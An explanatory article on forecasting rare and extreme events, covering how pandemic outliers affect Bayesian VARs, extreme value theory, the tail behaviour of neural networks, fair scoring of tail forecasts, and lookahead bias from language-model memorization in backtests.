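Carriero and colleagues also tried deletion, replacing every value more than five interquartile ranges from the median with an estimate. The forecast ranges were usually narrower still, and dummies for every month since March 2020 produced the narrowest. The researchers scored each model by adding up the log of the probability it had given to the next month's data. From March 2020 to February 2021, deletion scored about 950 points below ordinary stochastic volatility, a very large gap. A version of stochastic volatility with rare outliers but without heavy tails scored best. Nearly all of the outlier models' advantage over ordinary stochastic volatility came from March to June 2020.

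A method designed for one crisis might forecast poorly in normal times, so Carriero and colleagues also compared forecasts for 1975 to 2017. Their preferred model's point forecasts were about as accurate as those of ordinary stochastic volatility. Its CRPS, an error score for the whole forecast distribution, was 2–6% lower a year ahead and up to 15% lower two years ahead. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, however, ordinary stochastic volatility fitted the data best, so allowing for outliers makes the fit slightly worse when none occur.

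### Judging the choices with hindsight

*A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) compared 19 models on ten quarterly US series, with forecasts starting from the end of 2020 and data to the third quarter of 2025. The table shows six of the models. Log scores closer to zero and lower point errors are better. The models in the last two rows belong to a different family, so they are best compared with each other.

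| Model | Log score, one quarter ahead | Log score, one year ahead | Point error, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance, bell curve | −15.08 | −18.23 | 1.45 |
| Constant variance, heavy tails | −14.11 | −17.21 | 1.38 |
| Stochastic volatility, bell curve | −13.21 | −17.11 | 1.39 |
| Stochastic volatility, heavy tails | −13.41 | −17.63 | 1.38 |
| Constant variance, second family | −15.94 | −17.80 | 1.31 |
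| The same with Lenza and Primiceri's scaling | −16.19 | −18.76 | 1.39 |

Stochastic volatility helped most. Heavy tails were a good substitute for it, but adding them to models that already had stochastic volatility was not useful. In forecasts one quarter ahead, adding them slightly worsened the score in all six pairs of such models.

The last two rows count against the advice to give extreme observations special treatment. The model that treated the pandemic as ordinary data scored better than the one that scaled it down, and its point forecasts a year ahead had the lowest error of all 19 models. But the test has at most 19 forecasts one quarter ahead, and it begins after the collapse, so a model gets no credit for having allowed for a collapse. The test also doesn't include a model that leaves out the pandemic months.

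Hartwig's comparison, which covers the collapse itself, suggests that the choice of method matters less when a model has more variables. Among models with six variables, the typical error in forecasting output a year ahead was 30.5 with a bell curve and 9.0 with heavy tails. With 20 variables, it was 4.7 for both. Hartwig treats these figures as suggestive because they cover only about two years.

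He also found that outliers can do damage in a less obvious way, by changing a model's initial assumptions. Bayesian VARs usually start from a prior, which assumes that most coefficients are near zero, and modellers set its strength from each variable's past volatility. The pandemic made employment look more than six times as volatile, which made the prior on its coefficients about 42 times tighter. The tighter prior improved some forecasts of employment and output early in the pandemic, but prevented a 20-variable model from following the rise in inflation in 2021. Measuring volatility with medians instead of squares avoided most of this tightening.

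The New York Fed redesigned its forecasting model along these lines. It suspended its weekly estimate of current output growth in September 2021 and relaunched it two years later. In the new model, every shock is the product of a slowly changing volatility, a separate outlier factor and an ordinary random draw.

### A recording error, a one-off or a new regime

The right treatment depends on what the extreme observation is. If the −15 is a typing mistake, the modeller should remove it from the data altogether. Carriero and colleagues point out that excluding it from the estimation isn't enough, because the forecast also starts from the latest value. With a coefficient of 0.5, the forecast for the month after a −15 is −7.5, even if the modeller estimated the coefficient without the −15. That forecast is sensible only if the fall was real.

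Of the possible causes of an extreme observation, a recording error is usually the quickest to identify, because the evidence comes from outside the series. The analyst can check the original record, wait for the next revision or see whether related series moved too. In the spring of 2020 most related series did move, which immediately ruled out a recording error.

Knowing the cause of an extreme observation can also help identify it early as a one-off. US industrial production jumped in December 1959 because a steel strike had ended, and real personal income rose by about 12% in April 2020 because of government relief payments. These causes were reason enough to doubt, without waiting for more data, that either change would become the monthly norm. Such months should have little influence on the coefficients, but the forecast distribution should still allow for similar ones.

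Schorfheide and Song think it is sensible to exclude the pandemic observations if the pandemic was an unusually large shock to an economy that otherwise worked as before. If the pandemic changed how the economy works, they would include the new observations and perhaps give less weight to the old ones.

Without outside knowledge, a forecaster can tell a one-off from a new regime only from later observations, and how long that takes depends on what has changed. For the earlier series with standard deviation 1, the table shows roughly how many months it takes, on average, for the evidence to favour the correct explanation by 20 to 1.

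| Possible lasting change after the −15 | Months needed if it happened | Months needed if it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The average moves to −15 | 1 | 1 |
| The average falls by 1 | 6 | 6 |
| The standard deviation doubles | 4 | 9 |
| Half of each change carries over to the next month | 18 | 24 |

Changes in how one value affects the next take longest to detect because ordinary months contain little information about them, but the month right after the shock is an exception. If half of each change carries over, that month should bring a fall of about 7.5 instead of no change. At least for very large falls, this one observation is nearly enough to show whether changes carry over. Deleting a block of months around a shock discards this evidence.

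Real cases take longer than the table suggests, because the forecaster doesn't know in advance which change to look for. Shang and colleagues' ten-variable model has 410 coefficients, any of which might have changed. Carriero and colleagues considered a year of pandemic data too short for a formal test of whether the economy's dynamics had changed. They found that most coefficients in their stochastic volatility models had barely changed since January 2020, but models that give the pandemic months little weight would show little change even if the dynamics had changed.

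Hartwig's results hint at a change in the economy's dynamics that took longer to appear. His models with outlier-robust errors made nearly the same forecasts for 2021 whether he estimated them on data to the end of 2019 or to the end of 2020. With data to early 2022, the forecasts changed visibly, and those from the 20-variable versions followed the rise in inflation closely. Those data already included the inflation being forecast, so the results don't show that anyone could have known of the change in 2020.

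## How well can past extremes predict the odds of larger ones?

A forecast distribution that allows for another crash also needs an estimate of how bad that crash could be. Most records contain very few extreme events but many more fairly large ones. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the fairly large events to estimate the odds of events larger than any on record. Engineers use it to set the height of flood walls, and insurers to price disaster coverage.

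### Extending the tail

Analysts often use a method called peaks over threshold. They choose a high threshold u and keep only the observations above it. To the excesses, which are the amounts by which those observations pass the threshold, they fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution. They then extend the curve to sizes that the record doesn't contain. For an observation X above the threshold, the curve gives

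P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ [1 + γ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/γ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the tail index γ sets how slowly the probability falls as events get larger. If γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), so each increase of σ in x divides the probability by about 2.7. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy, and far from the centre each doubling of the event's size divides the probability by about 2^(1/γ), which is about 10 when γ is 0.3. If γ is negative, no event can be larger than u − σ/γ.

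Suppose a share index loses more than 3% on 2% of trading days, or about five days a year, and the scale is 1%. A 10% loss is 7 points above the 3% threshold. With a tail index of 0.3, the chance that a loss above 3% also exceeds 10% is (1 + 0.3 × 7)^(−1/0.3), or 2.3%. Multiplying by 2% gives a daily chance of 0.046%, or about once every 9 years at 252 trading days a year. The table compares this with two smaller values of the tail index.

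| Tail index | 5% loss, once in | 10% loss, once in | 20% loss, once in | Average loss on days worse than −10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 months | 9 years | 82 years | 14.4% |
| 0.1 | 15 months | 40 years | 4,100 years | 11.9% |
| 0 | 18 months | 218 years | 4.8 million years | 11.0% |

The three curves give nearly the same estimate for 5% losses, which any long record contains. For 10% losses, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 25, and for 20% losses by a factor of about 58,000. A bank that wants enough capital to cover the worst day in a century would prepare for a loss of 21%, 12% or 9%, depending on the tail index.

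The method relies on a theorem from the 1970s. As the threshold rises towards the largest possible value, the distribution of the suitably rescaled excesses approaches the generalized Pareto form. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares this with the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many kinds of data follow a bell curve. The 1970s theorem requires the tail to settle into a regular shape, as the tails of most well-known distributions do.

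However, the theorem describes a limit that no analyst can reach in practice. A very high threshold leaves too few excesses for a reliable fit, while a low one includes ordinary days whose losses may follow a different pattern. If the generalized Pareto form holds above a threshold u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same tail index and a scale of σ + γ(v − u). Analysts therefore try several thresholds and look for a range where the estimated tail index stays roughly constant.

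The method also assumes that future events come from the same distribution as past ones, and the standard formulas for its error treat the excesses as independent. Engelke and colleagues review only cases where the distribution stays the same but the part that matters is far from most of the data.

### Why decades of data leave the tail index uncertain

The odds of a larger extreme depend mostly on the tail index, γ, which is hard to estimate because only the excesses provide information about it. With k independent excesses, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate has a standard error of about (1 + γ)/√k. Suppose the best estimate of γ for the share index is 0.1. The table shows how much uncertainty remains, including uncertainty about the scale.

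| Length of record | Losses above 3% | 95% interval for the tail index | 95% interval for a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 101 | −0.11 to 0.31 | Once in 6 to 290 years |
| 40 years | 202 | −0.05 to 0.25 | Once in 10 to 160 years |
| 100 years | 504 | 0.00 to 0.20 | Once in 17 to 96 years |

Twenty years of daily data contain more than 5,000 observations but can't rule out a tail index of either 0 or 0.3. Even a 20-year record with no 10% loss is weak evidence about the tail index, because the chance of such a record is 91% if the index is 0, 61% if it is 0.1 and 10% if it is 0.3.

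The real uncertainty is larger because big losses tend to cluster during crises. If they came in runs of five, the 101 losses would be only about 20 separate episodes. As with floods, older data may no longer apply. Pooling several markets adds little information if the same crisis hit them all.

Heavy tails also make ordinary averages unreliable. The variance is infinite if the tail index is 0.5 or more, and the mean is infinite if it is 1 or more. Between those values, the mean is finite, but a sample average approaches it slowly. Halving the typical error of an average normally takes four times as much data, but with a tail index of 0.8 it takes 32 times as much.

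A few enormous events make up much of the long-run total. If insurance claims follow a pure power law with a tail index of 0.8, the largest 0.1% account for 25% of the total cost. A file of 300 claims has a 74% chance of containing none this large, so its average will probably be too low until one arrives and raises it sharply. With a tail index of 0.3, the largest 0.1% account for less than 1% of the total cost. Even then, estimates of the variance are unstable because they depend on squared claim sizes.

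### What neural networks do beyond their data

Nothing built into machine-learning models makes them extrapolate correctly beyond the extremes in their data. Engelke and colleagues explain that flexible models such as neural networks assume almost nothing about how the data arise. This helps them fit complicated patterns where data are plentiful, but their predictions are arbitrary where there are no data.

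How a neural network predicts beyond its training data depends on its design. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Because a network combines a finite number of these units, its predictions eventually follow a straight line in any direction. Suppose storm damage grows with the cube of wind speed, and a network has learned this accurately up to 30 metres per second. If its predictions continue from there in a straight line with the true curve's slope at that point, they will be 35% too low at 50 metres per second. The slope could also be wrong, because the network has no data at higher speeds to constrain it. A random forest, which averages the outcomes of similar training cases, can't predict more damage than the worst case it was trained on.

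Networks that generate whole scenarios, such as a simulated market day, have a related limitation. They typically draw random noise from a bell curve and transform it. Suppose the network turns a noise value of zero into a loss of zero and stretches distances by at most a factor of 10. A loss above 50 then requires a noise value more than 5 from zero, which has a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million. A loss above 100 requires a value more than 10 from zero, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10²². Under a heavy tail with an index of 0.3, a loss twice as large would be only about 10 times rarer. A larger stretching factor can imitate a heavy tail over the range of the training data, but the probability still drops sharply further out. Engelke and colleagues report proofs that such generators produce light tails from bell-curve noise and bounded values from uniform noise.

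One remedy is to give the generator heavy-tailed noise. Another is to fit generalized Pareto tails to each variable separately and let the network learn only how the variables move together. Neither guarantees realistic simulations when several variables are extreme at once. A standard ReLU generator, for example, concentrates its joint extremes in a limited number of directions. For two shares, the ratio between their losses in the most severe simulated crashes would nearly always take one of a few fixed values.

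### Adding extreme value theory to a learning model

The stock example has one fixed tail, but the risk of a large loss depends on current conditions. Engelke and colleagues describe a way to account for this by combining machine learning with the generalized Pareto formula. An ordinary machine-learning method first estimates a moderately high limit for the current conditions, such as the loss that only 5% of similar days exceed. A second model, which can be a random forest or a neural network, uses the same conditions to estimate the scale and tail index of the excesses over that limit. The formula then extrapolates to larger losses, so the learning models only have to interpolate between familiar conditions.

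This makes the shortage of data worse, because each set of conditions has only a fraction of the excesses, so the modeller has to assume that the tail changes gradually or depends on only a few inputs. Part of the review therefore covers methods that reduce a long list of predictors to the few combinations that matter for extreme outcomes.

Extrapolation is a different problem when the inputs themselves are extreme, such as rainfall heavier than any in the training data. One method from the review converts rainfall and river flow to a common scale. On that scale, the median flow in many cases follows nearly a straight line when rainfall is high. This line has a mathematical justification, though only up to a limit that depends on the amount of data, whereas a ReLU network continues in a straight line only because of how it is built. Another method assumes that the curve bends no more sharply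 beyond the data than within them, and gives an upper and a lower bound instead of a single prediction. Engelke and colleagues conclude that no method will be best for every problem, because each depends on assumptions that suit some processes and not others.

The same shortage affects conformal prediction, a popular way to add error ranges to any model. It measures the model's errors on held-out cases and sets the range wide enough to cover the required share of them. With 999 held-out cases, it can guarantee a range that misses at most one outcome in 1,000, but not a range that misses at most one in 10,000. Fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the held-out errors can extend the range, but the guarantee then depends on assumptions about the tail and holds only approximately for a finite sample.

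### Training networks to forecast extremes

The most direct way to give a forecasting network a heavy tail is to change the distribution it outputs. In *DeepLévy*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) use mixtures of Lévy stable distributions, which can be lopsided and have far heavier tails than a bell curve. Most of these distributions have no simple formula for their density, so they trained the network on the characteristic function, a mathematical transform of the distribution that does have a simple formula. They compared the model with ten others on hourly Bitcoin returns, daily Covid-19 cases and artificial data drawn from Lévy distributions. The table shows the average results for three of the models on two error scores, CRPS and a version of it focused on the tails. Lower scores are better.

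| Forecast distribution | CRPS | Tail-CRPS | Outcomes outside the 99.5% range (ideal: 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.317 | 0.583 | 6.8% |
| Mixture of Student's t distributions | 0.266 | 0.479 | 3.5% |
| Mixture of Lévy distributions | 0.293 | 0.461 | 2.4% |

Student's t distribution accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the tail score. The Lévy mixture improved the tail score by a further 4%, but its overall score was 10% worse than the t mixture's. Extreme outcomes were still nearly five times as common as the Lévy model predicted.

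Part of the loss in overall accuracy may come from how heavy the model's tails are. The settings Yang and colleagues chose imply a tail index of at least 0.51, so the model assumes infinite variance for every series, with much heavier tails than any in the stock example. The tests also favour the model, because a third of the datasets came from Lévy distributions and the researchers scored the real data only on periods they had selected for heavy tails. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy the model would lose in calm periods.

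*EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) uses extreme value theory differently, to train a network that forecasts whether an event will happen. The main test is on solar flares, bursts of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt radio and satellites. The network takes a short sequence of magnetic measurements from an active region of the Sun and estimates the chance of a flare within 24, 48 or 72 hours. During training, an extra term fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the network's highest scores in each batch of examples. The researchers discard this part of the model after training.

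Skill here is the share of flare cases that the model caught minus the share of quiet cases in which it raised a false alarm. For flares of class M5 or stronger within 72 hours, the model's average skill was 0.966, compared with a published 0.729 for an earlier model, SolarFlareNet. The new model also scored higher on the weaker and more common C-class flares, 0.966 against 0.702 over 72 hours, so there was no sign that the focus on rare events had reduced accuracy on common ones.

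False alarms matter more than these scores suggest, because quiet cases far outnumber flares. The M5 test had 104 cases with a flare and 71,625 without. At one alarm threshold, the model caught 92 of the 104 flare cases and raised 45 false alarms. At a lower threshold it caught all 104 but raised 115 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings were wrong. The measurements are only 12 minutes apart, so many of the 104 cases probably come from the same few flares.

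The evidence that extreme value theory caused the improvement is weak. In a shorter set of training runs, removing the Pareto term lowered the average skill from 0.746 to 0.461. But removing it together with another component, which estimates uncertainty, lowered skill only to 0.640. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 0.15 to 0.37. Other components had larger effects, including an extra output trained on the same yes-or-no answer. The Pareto term also can't estimate the odds of a record flare, because it describes the network's scores and not the sizes of flares.

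Models can also focus training on large events without using extreme value theory. In *xTime*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) define four levels of rarity, with the top 1% of values as the most extreme. They train a separate network for each level, and each network for a rarer level learns partly from the network for the level below. Another network then weights the forecasts. Like peaks over threshold, this method uses fairly large events to learn about larger ones, but it does not use a formula for the tail.

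The loss function also penalizes forecasts that are too low much more than forecasts that are too high. When the true value is extreme and the forecast covers 24 steps, the penalty is about 0.35 for a forecast that is 0.3 too low and about 0.012 for one that is 0.3 too high.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four datasets against eight other models, including Chronos, a large model trained on many different series. The table compares the method's squared errors with the best result among the other models in each column.

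| Dataset | Extreme points: xTime | Extreme points: best other | All points: xTime | All points: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Italian air quality | 0.324 | 0.358 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Wind speed | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Wave height | 0.596 | 0.618 | 0.088 | 0.135 |

Accuracy improved on the extreme points without getting worse overall. The Italian result is based on very little data, since the whole series contains only 11 extreme points. Li and colleagues also chose the extreme points by their actual values, which favours a model that tends to forecast high, and they did not count false alarms. The lower overall errors suggest that any such tendency was not severe. But events in the top 1% are fairly common, and the test doesn't show how the method would handle an event larger than any in the training data.

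### Making artificial extremes

If extreme events are too rare for training, another option is to generate more of them. Real storms and traffic jams develop over time, so producing a few large numbers isn't enough. *E4GEN* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined two existing diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. A standard light-tailed model matched the overall distribution of the real data but not its tail. A heavy-tailed model produced more large values but didn't reproduce the narrow range in which many real extremes fell. *E4GEN* therefore represents each extreme event by its timing, intensity and shape, and adds this information late in the generation, after the trend and seasonal pattern have formed.

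In *TailBooster*, Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra (2026) tested whether artificial extremes improve predictions of long flight delays. They trained one generator on 60,767 US flight records and others only on the flights with extreme delays or flight times. A filter then removed implausible generated records, such as those with a short flight time for a long distance. The researchers trained six types of prediction model on different versions of the data and tested them on real flights with extreme delays. The table shows the average error for two of the models.

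| Training data | Random forest | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Real flights | 12.1 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Artificial flights, ordinary generator | 38.9 minutes | 34.4 minutes |
| Artificial flights, with added extremes | 17.4 minutes | 14.9 minutes |
| Real flights plus artificial extremes | 4.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

Adding extremes made the artificial data much more useful, though still not as good as real data. The improvement in the last row may come from overlap between the training and test data, rather than from artificial flights adding information that the real ones lack. Aly and colleagues define the last training set as all the real flights plus the artificial extremes, and they report splitting only the original dataset into training and test parts. Unless they also removed the test flights from the combined set, the models were tested on flights already used to train them.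 That would fit with the random forest improving the most, since it can reproduce its training data closely.

The models were also trained and tested only on extreme flights, so the results don't show whether predictions for ordinary flights got worse or how often a model would wrongly predict a long delay. The artificial values stayed within the range of the real ones, so they could help a model learn about delays like those on record, but they provide no evidence about how much longer a delay could be.

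### The timing of the next extreme

An estimate that a 10% loss happens about once in 9 years is an average, not a schedule. If such losses are independent, the chance of at least one is about 11% in any year and 63% over 9 years. The odds don't increase after a long quiet period or drop to zero after a crash. The fitted curve estimates how often large losses occur and how large they are, but not the date of the next one.

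Forecasting when an extreme event will happen requires an input that changes beforehand. The solar flare model can warn of particular flares because the magnetic field of an active region often changes before a flare, and the network would need those measurements whichever distribution it was trained with. For shares, recent volatility is such an input, because large losses cluster. But a tail estimate that depends on volatility would still give little warning of the first large loss after a period when prices moved very little.

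## How can forecasts of rare events be tested fairly?

A model can give the correct probability of a crash and still seem to have failed when the crash comes, because its point forecast for that day was ordinary. A fair test is one that a perfect forecaster would pass. Several common tests don't meet this standard, mainly when they are applied to the rare events people care about most. Language models are also hard to test fairly because they may have learned the outcome during training.

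### Why a good point forecast looks too calm

Most forecasting models minimize squared error, which makes the conditional mean, μ, their target. If σ² is the variance of the possible outcomes, a forecast f has an expected squared error of

σ² + (f − μ)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when f equals μ. But μ is usually smoother than any single outcome.

Suppose a storm will hit a town at either 6 a.m. or noon, with equal chance. The wind will be 30 metres per second when the storm hits and 10 at the other time. The conditional mean is 20 at both times, which can't happen, but its squared errors always add up to 10² + 10² = 200. A forecaster who picks one of the two real possibilities has a total squared error of 0 half the time and 20² + 20² = 800 the other half, or 400 on average. The mean forecast therefore has half the average squared error, although it never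 includes the peak.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that this is why AI weather models that give a single value smooth out local peaks. A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible outcome, including its peaks. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing these two kinds of forecast confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

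### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose each day's outcome is the sum of a signal, which the forecaster knows, and noise, which nobody can know. Both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the ideal point forecast is the signal. The outcome exceeds 3 on about 1.7% of days. On those days the average outcome is about 3.5 and the average ideal forecast is about 1.75, so the ideal forecast seems too low by half. This happens because very large outcomes usually need both a high signal and high noise, and the signal supplies only half of the total on average.

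With a threshold of 4, the outcomes average 4.4 and the ideal forecasts average 2.2. The shortfall has grown even though the forecasts are still ideal. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for a given set of information, raising the threshold never reduces the expected shortfall of an ideal mean forecast. A larger shortfall on more extreme events is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model can't forecast beyond its training data.

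Now suppose a rival adds 1.75 to the ideal forecast every day. The table shows the average squared errors.

| Days in the test | Ideal forecast | Rival's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Days with an outcome above 3 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

The rival has no extra information and does four times worse overall, but it does much better on the extreme days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem. If the public judges forecasters only after disasters, honest forecasters look incompetent next to those who always predict disaster.

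The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 killed 309 people. Italian prosecutors put seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Punishing missed warnings gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate, and the same incentive exists in ordinary business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which people ask whether anyone predicted it. If nobody asks about the forecast on other days, the forecaster does best by always exaggerating demand.

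Sorting the days by forecast instead of outcome avoids the problem. On days when the ideal forecast is above 3, the forecasts and the outcomes both average 3.3. On days when the rival's forecast is above 3, the forecasts average 3.5 but the outcomes average 1.7.

The dilemma is most serious when little is predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough in their simulations, the honest forecast scored better even when only extreme outcomes were counted.

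### Scores that count misses and false alarms

A better test scores the forecast probabilities on every day, including the days when nothing happened. The score should be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the usual choice is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

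Brier score = (p − o)².

A lower score is better. If the true probability is q, a forecast probability of p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, extends this to a whole distribution. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and let y be the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

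where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is z or lower and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or lower?", added up over every possible z. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the part that matters to the user, such as the values above a threshold r:

twCRPS = ∫ᵣ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Van Velthoven and colleagues give the example of a place where the record temperature is 40°C and the forecast is a normal curve with mean 41°C and standard deviation 1°C. The table adds two other forecasts with the same standard deviation and shows the threshold-weighted score above 40°C for two possible outcomes.

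| Mean of the forecast | Chance given to a new record | Score if it reaches 43°C | Score if it reaches only 38°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C | 16% | 2.84 | 0.01 |
| 41°C | 84% | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 43°C | 99.9% | 0.23 | 2.44 |

The 39°C forecast scores poorly if the record is broken, which is a miss. The 43°C forecast scores poorly if the record stands, which is a false alarm. If 38°C and 43°C were the only possible outcomes, the hottest forecast would have a better expected score than the coolest only if the chance of 43°C were above 48%.

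Lerch and colleagues compared the scores in a simulation in which noise accounts for two thirds of the variance. One forecast uses the known signal, one ignores it, and one adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Adds 2.5 to the signal | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

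The exaggerated forecast has the best score when the test includes only extreme outcomes, and by far the worst scores in the other two columns. But the other two forecasts have nearly the same threshold-weighted score.

The same reversal appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues tested four models on US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For growth in the current quarter, a model with changing coefficients and volatility had a lower, and so better, CRPS than a simpler model with constant ones (0.292 against 0.330). In the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model scored slightly better (0.654 against 0.659). The threshold-weighted score, calculated over all quarters, again favored the more flexible model (0.052 against 0.062). Judging inflation forecasts only on high-inflation quarters made all four models appear more accurate a year ahead than in the current quarter.

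The threshold has to be fixed before the outcomes are known. Wessel and colleagues, for example, took theirs from earlier temperature records. The threshold-weighted score ignores everything below the threshold, so the ordinary CRPS is still needed to judge the rest of the distribution.

### How much a score can reveal about the tail

Even with a proper score, rare events provide little evidence. Suppose an event has a true chance of 2% a day. A forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 2%. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 3,100 trading days, or 12 years.

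Concentrating the score on the tail can make the problem worse. If no outcome in the test passes the threshold, the threshold-weighted score depends only on the forecasts, and the forecast that gives the least probability to extremes scores best. In the earlier share index example with a tail index of 0.3, a 10% daily loss occurs about once in 9 years, so about 56% of five-year tests would contain none. In all of those tests, a model that wrongly assumed a tail index of 0 would score better on losses above 10% than a model with the correct index.

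Lerch and colleagues found this effect in simulations with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. As the threshold rose, the test more often favored a normal curve over a heavier-tailed forecast that was closer to the truth. They concluded that weighted scores generally have little advantage over ordinary ones for detecting the better forecast.

Some differences between tails are almost invisible to average scores however they are weighted. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper score, two forecasts can have almost the same expected score and very different tails. Their proof mixes the true distribution G with a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution F. However small λ is, F dominates far enough out, so the mixture has the tail index of F. But the expected score approaches that of the true distribution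 as λ shrinks. With CRPS, the mixture's expected score is worse than the true distribution's by

λ² ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz.

Suppose a forecaster takes a correct normal curve and mixes in 0.1% of a distribution with a tail index of 0.5. The forecast's tail index rises from 0 to 0.5, but its expected loss is only a millionth of that from forecasting the heavy-tailed distribution alone.

So a good average score can't confirm a model's tail index or its largest possible value. The better tail score of the Lévy mixture in the previous section isn't evidence that its tail index was right. But the tail index is often used only to calculate something else. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users may want a high quantile, such as the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days, or the average loss beyond that point. Suitable scores exist for the quantile alone and for the quantile and the average together.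 A bank should see about 25 losses beyond its 1% limit in ten years, enough for a rough check. No bank has a long enough record to check an estimate of the worst day in a century, so that estimate depends on assumptions about the tail that scores can't verify. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same warnings about tail behaviour and sample size for newer machine-learning models.

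A good score also doesn't guarantee calibration, which means that events happen as often as forecast. Wessel and colleagues therefore check calibration in the tail separately. One of their checks divides the number of events by the sum of the forecast probabilities. A ratio near 1 is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, because opposite errors can cancel. For example, a model might forecast 4% on days when the true risk is 0%, and 0% on an equal number of days when it is 4%. Every forecast would be wrong, but the ratio would be about 1.

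### When the model already knows the outcome

Forecasters usually test a model with a backtest, which runs the model on past dates as if the future were unknown. Information from after the forecast date can easily leak into the test. Governments revise economic figures for years, so Lerch and colleagues gave each model only the figures published by the forecast date. Language models are harder to protect because they learn from enormous amounts of text up to a training cutoff. If a test uses events from before the cutoff, that text may describe what happened next.

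In July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the language model Llama 3.3 only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date of the jump, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If this model predicts a rise in a backtest that includes the loan announcement, nobody can tell whether it interpreted the news or remembered the result. This problem is probably worst for shocks, because journalists write so much about them afterwards.

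Gao and colleagues developed this query into a statistical test. For each company and date, they measured recall by adding the probabilities that the model gave to "up" and "down" rather than "unknown". Average recall was clearly above zero for the years before the model's cutoff in December 2023, and almost zero right after it. They then had the model predict returns from news headlines. The link between its prediction and the next day's return was about 32% stronger than usual when recall was one standard deviation higher. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall made no detectable difference.

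Simple precautions don't stop language models from recalling past outcomes. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall the exact values of important economic indicators from before their training cutoffs. Neither telling the models to respect a historical cutoff nor masking prevented this. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that if a model has seen the outcome, its forecast could come from skill or memory, and no analysis of the output can show which. Models are also unreliable about what was public on a given date. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a study in which they recalled the release dates of economic data only approximately, sometimes missing by several days.

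The *LEAF* benchmark offers a measure of how much hindsight can inflate results. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026) had two language models classify future share price movements from past prices alone. They compared the models' accuracy in a period before the training cutoffs (January 2023 to June 2024) with their accuracy in a later period (October 2025 to April 2026). The table shows four of the 16 comparisons.

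| Model and task | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one day ahead, three categories | 66.9% | 37.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one day ahead, three categories | 44.7% | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, six months ahead, three categories | 92.4% | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, six months ahead, five categories | 68.4% | 7.9% | 20.0% |

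On average, accuracy was 147% higher on the older data. Two very large gains, both for Claude Opus 4.6 with five categories, raise this average, and the median gain was about 99%. The last row also makes memory look more important than it is, because accuracy after the cutoff was well below chance. Tan and colleagues explain that the models rarely predicted large moves in this task, while most actual moves were large.

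The two periods also had different market conditions. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of backtests, warns that a drop in performance after the cutoff can't by itself prove memorization. Even so, memorization is by far the most likely explanation when a model given only past prices correctly classifies the next day's move two-thirds of the time.

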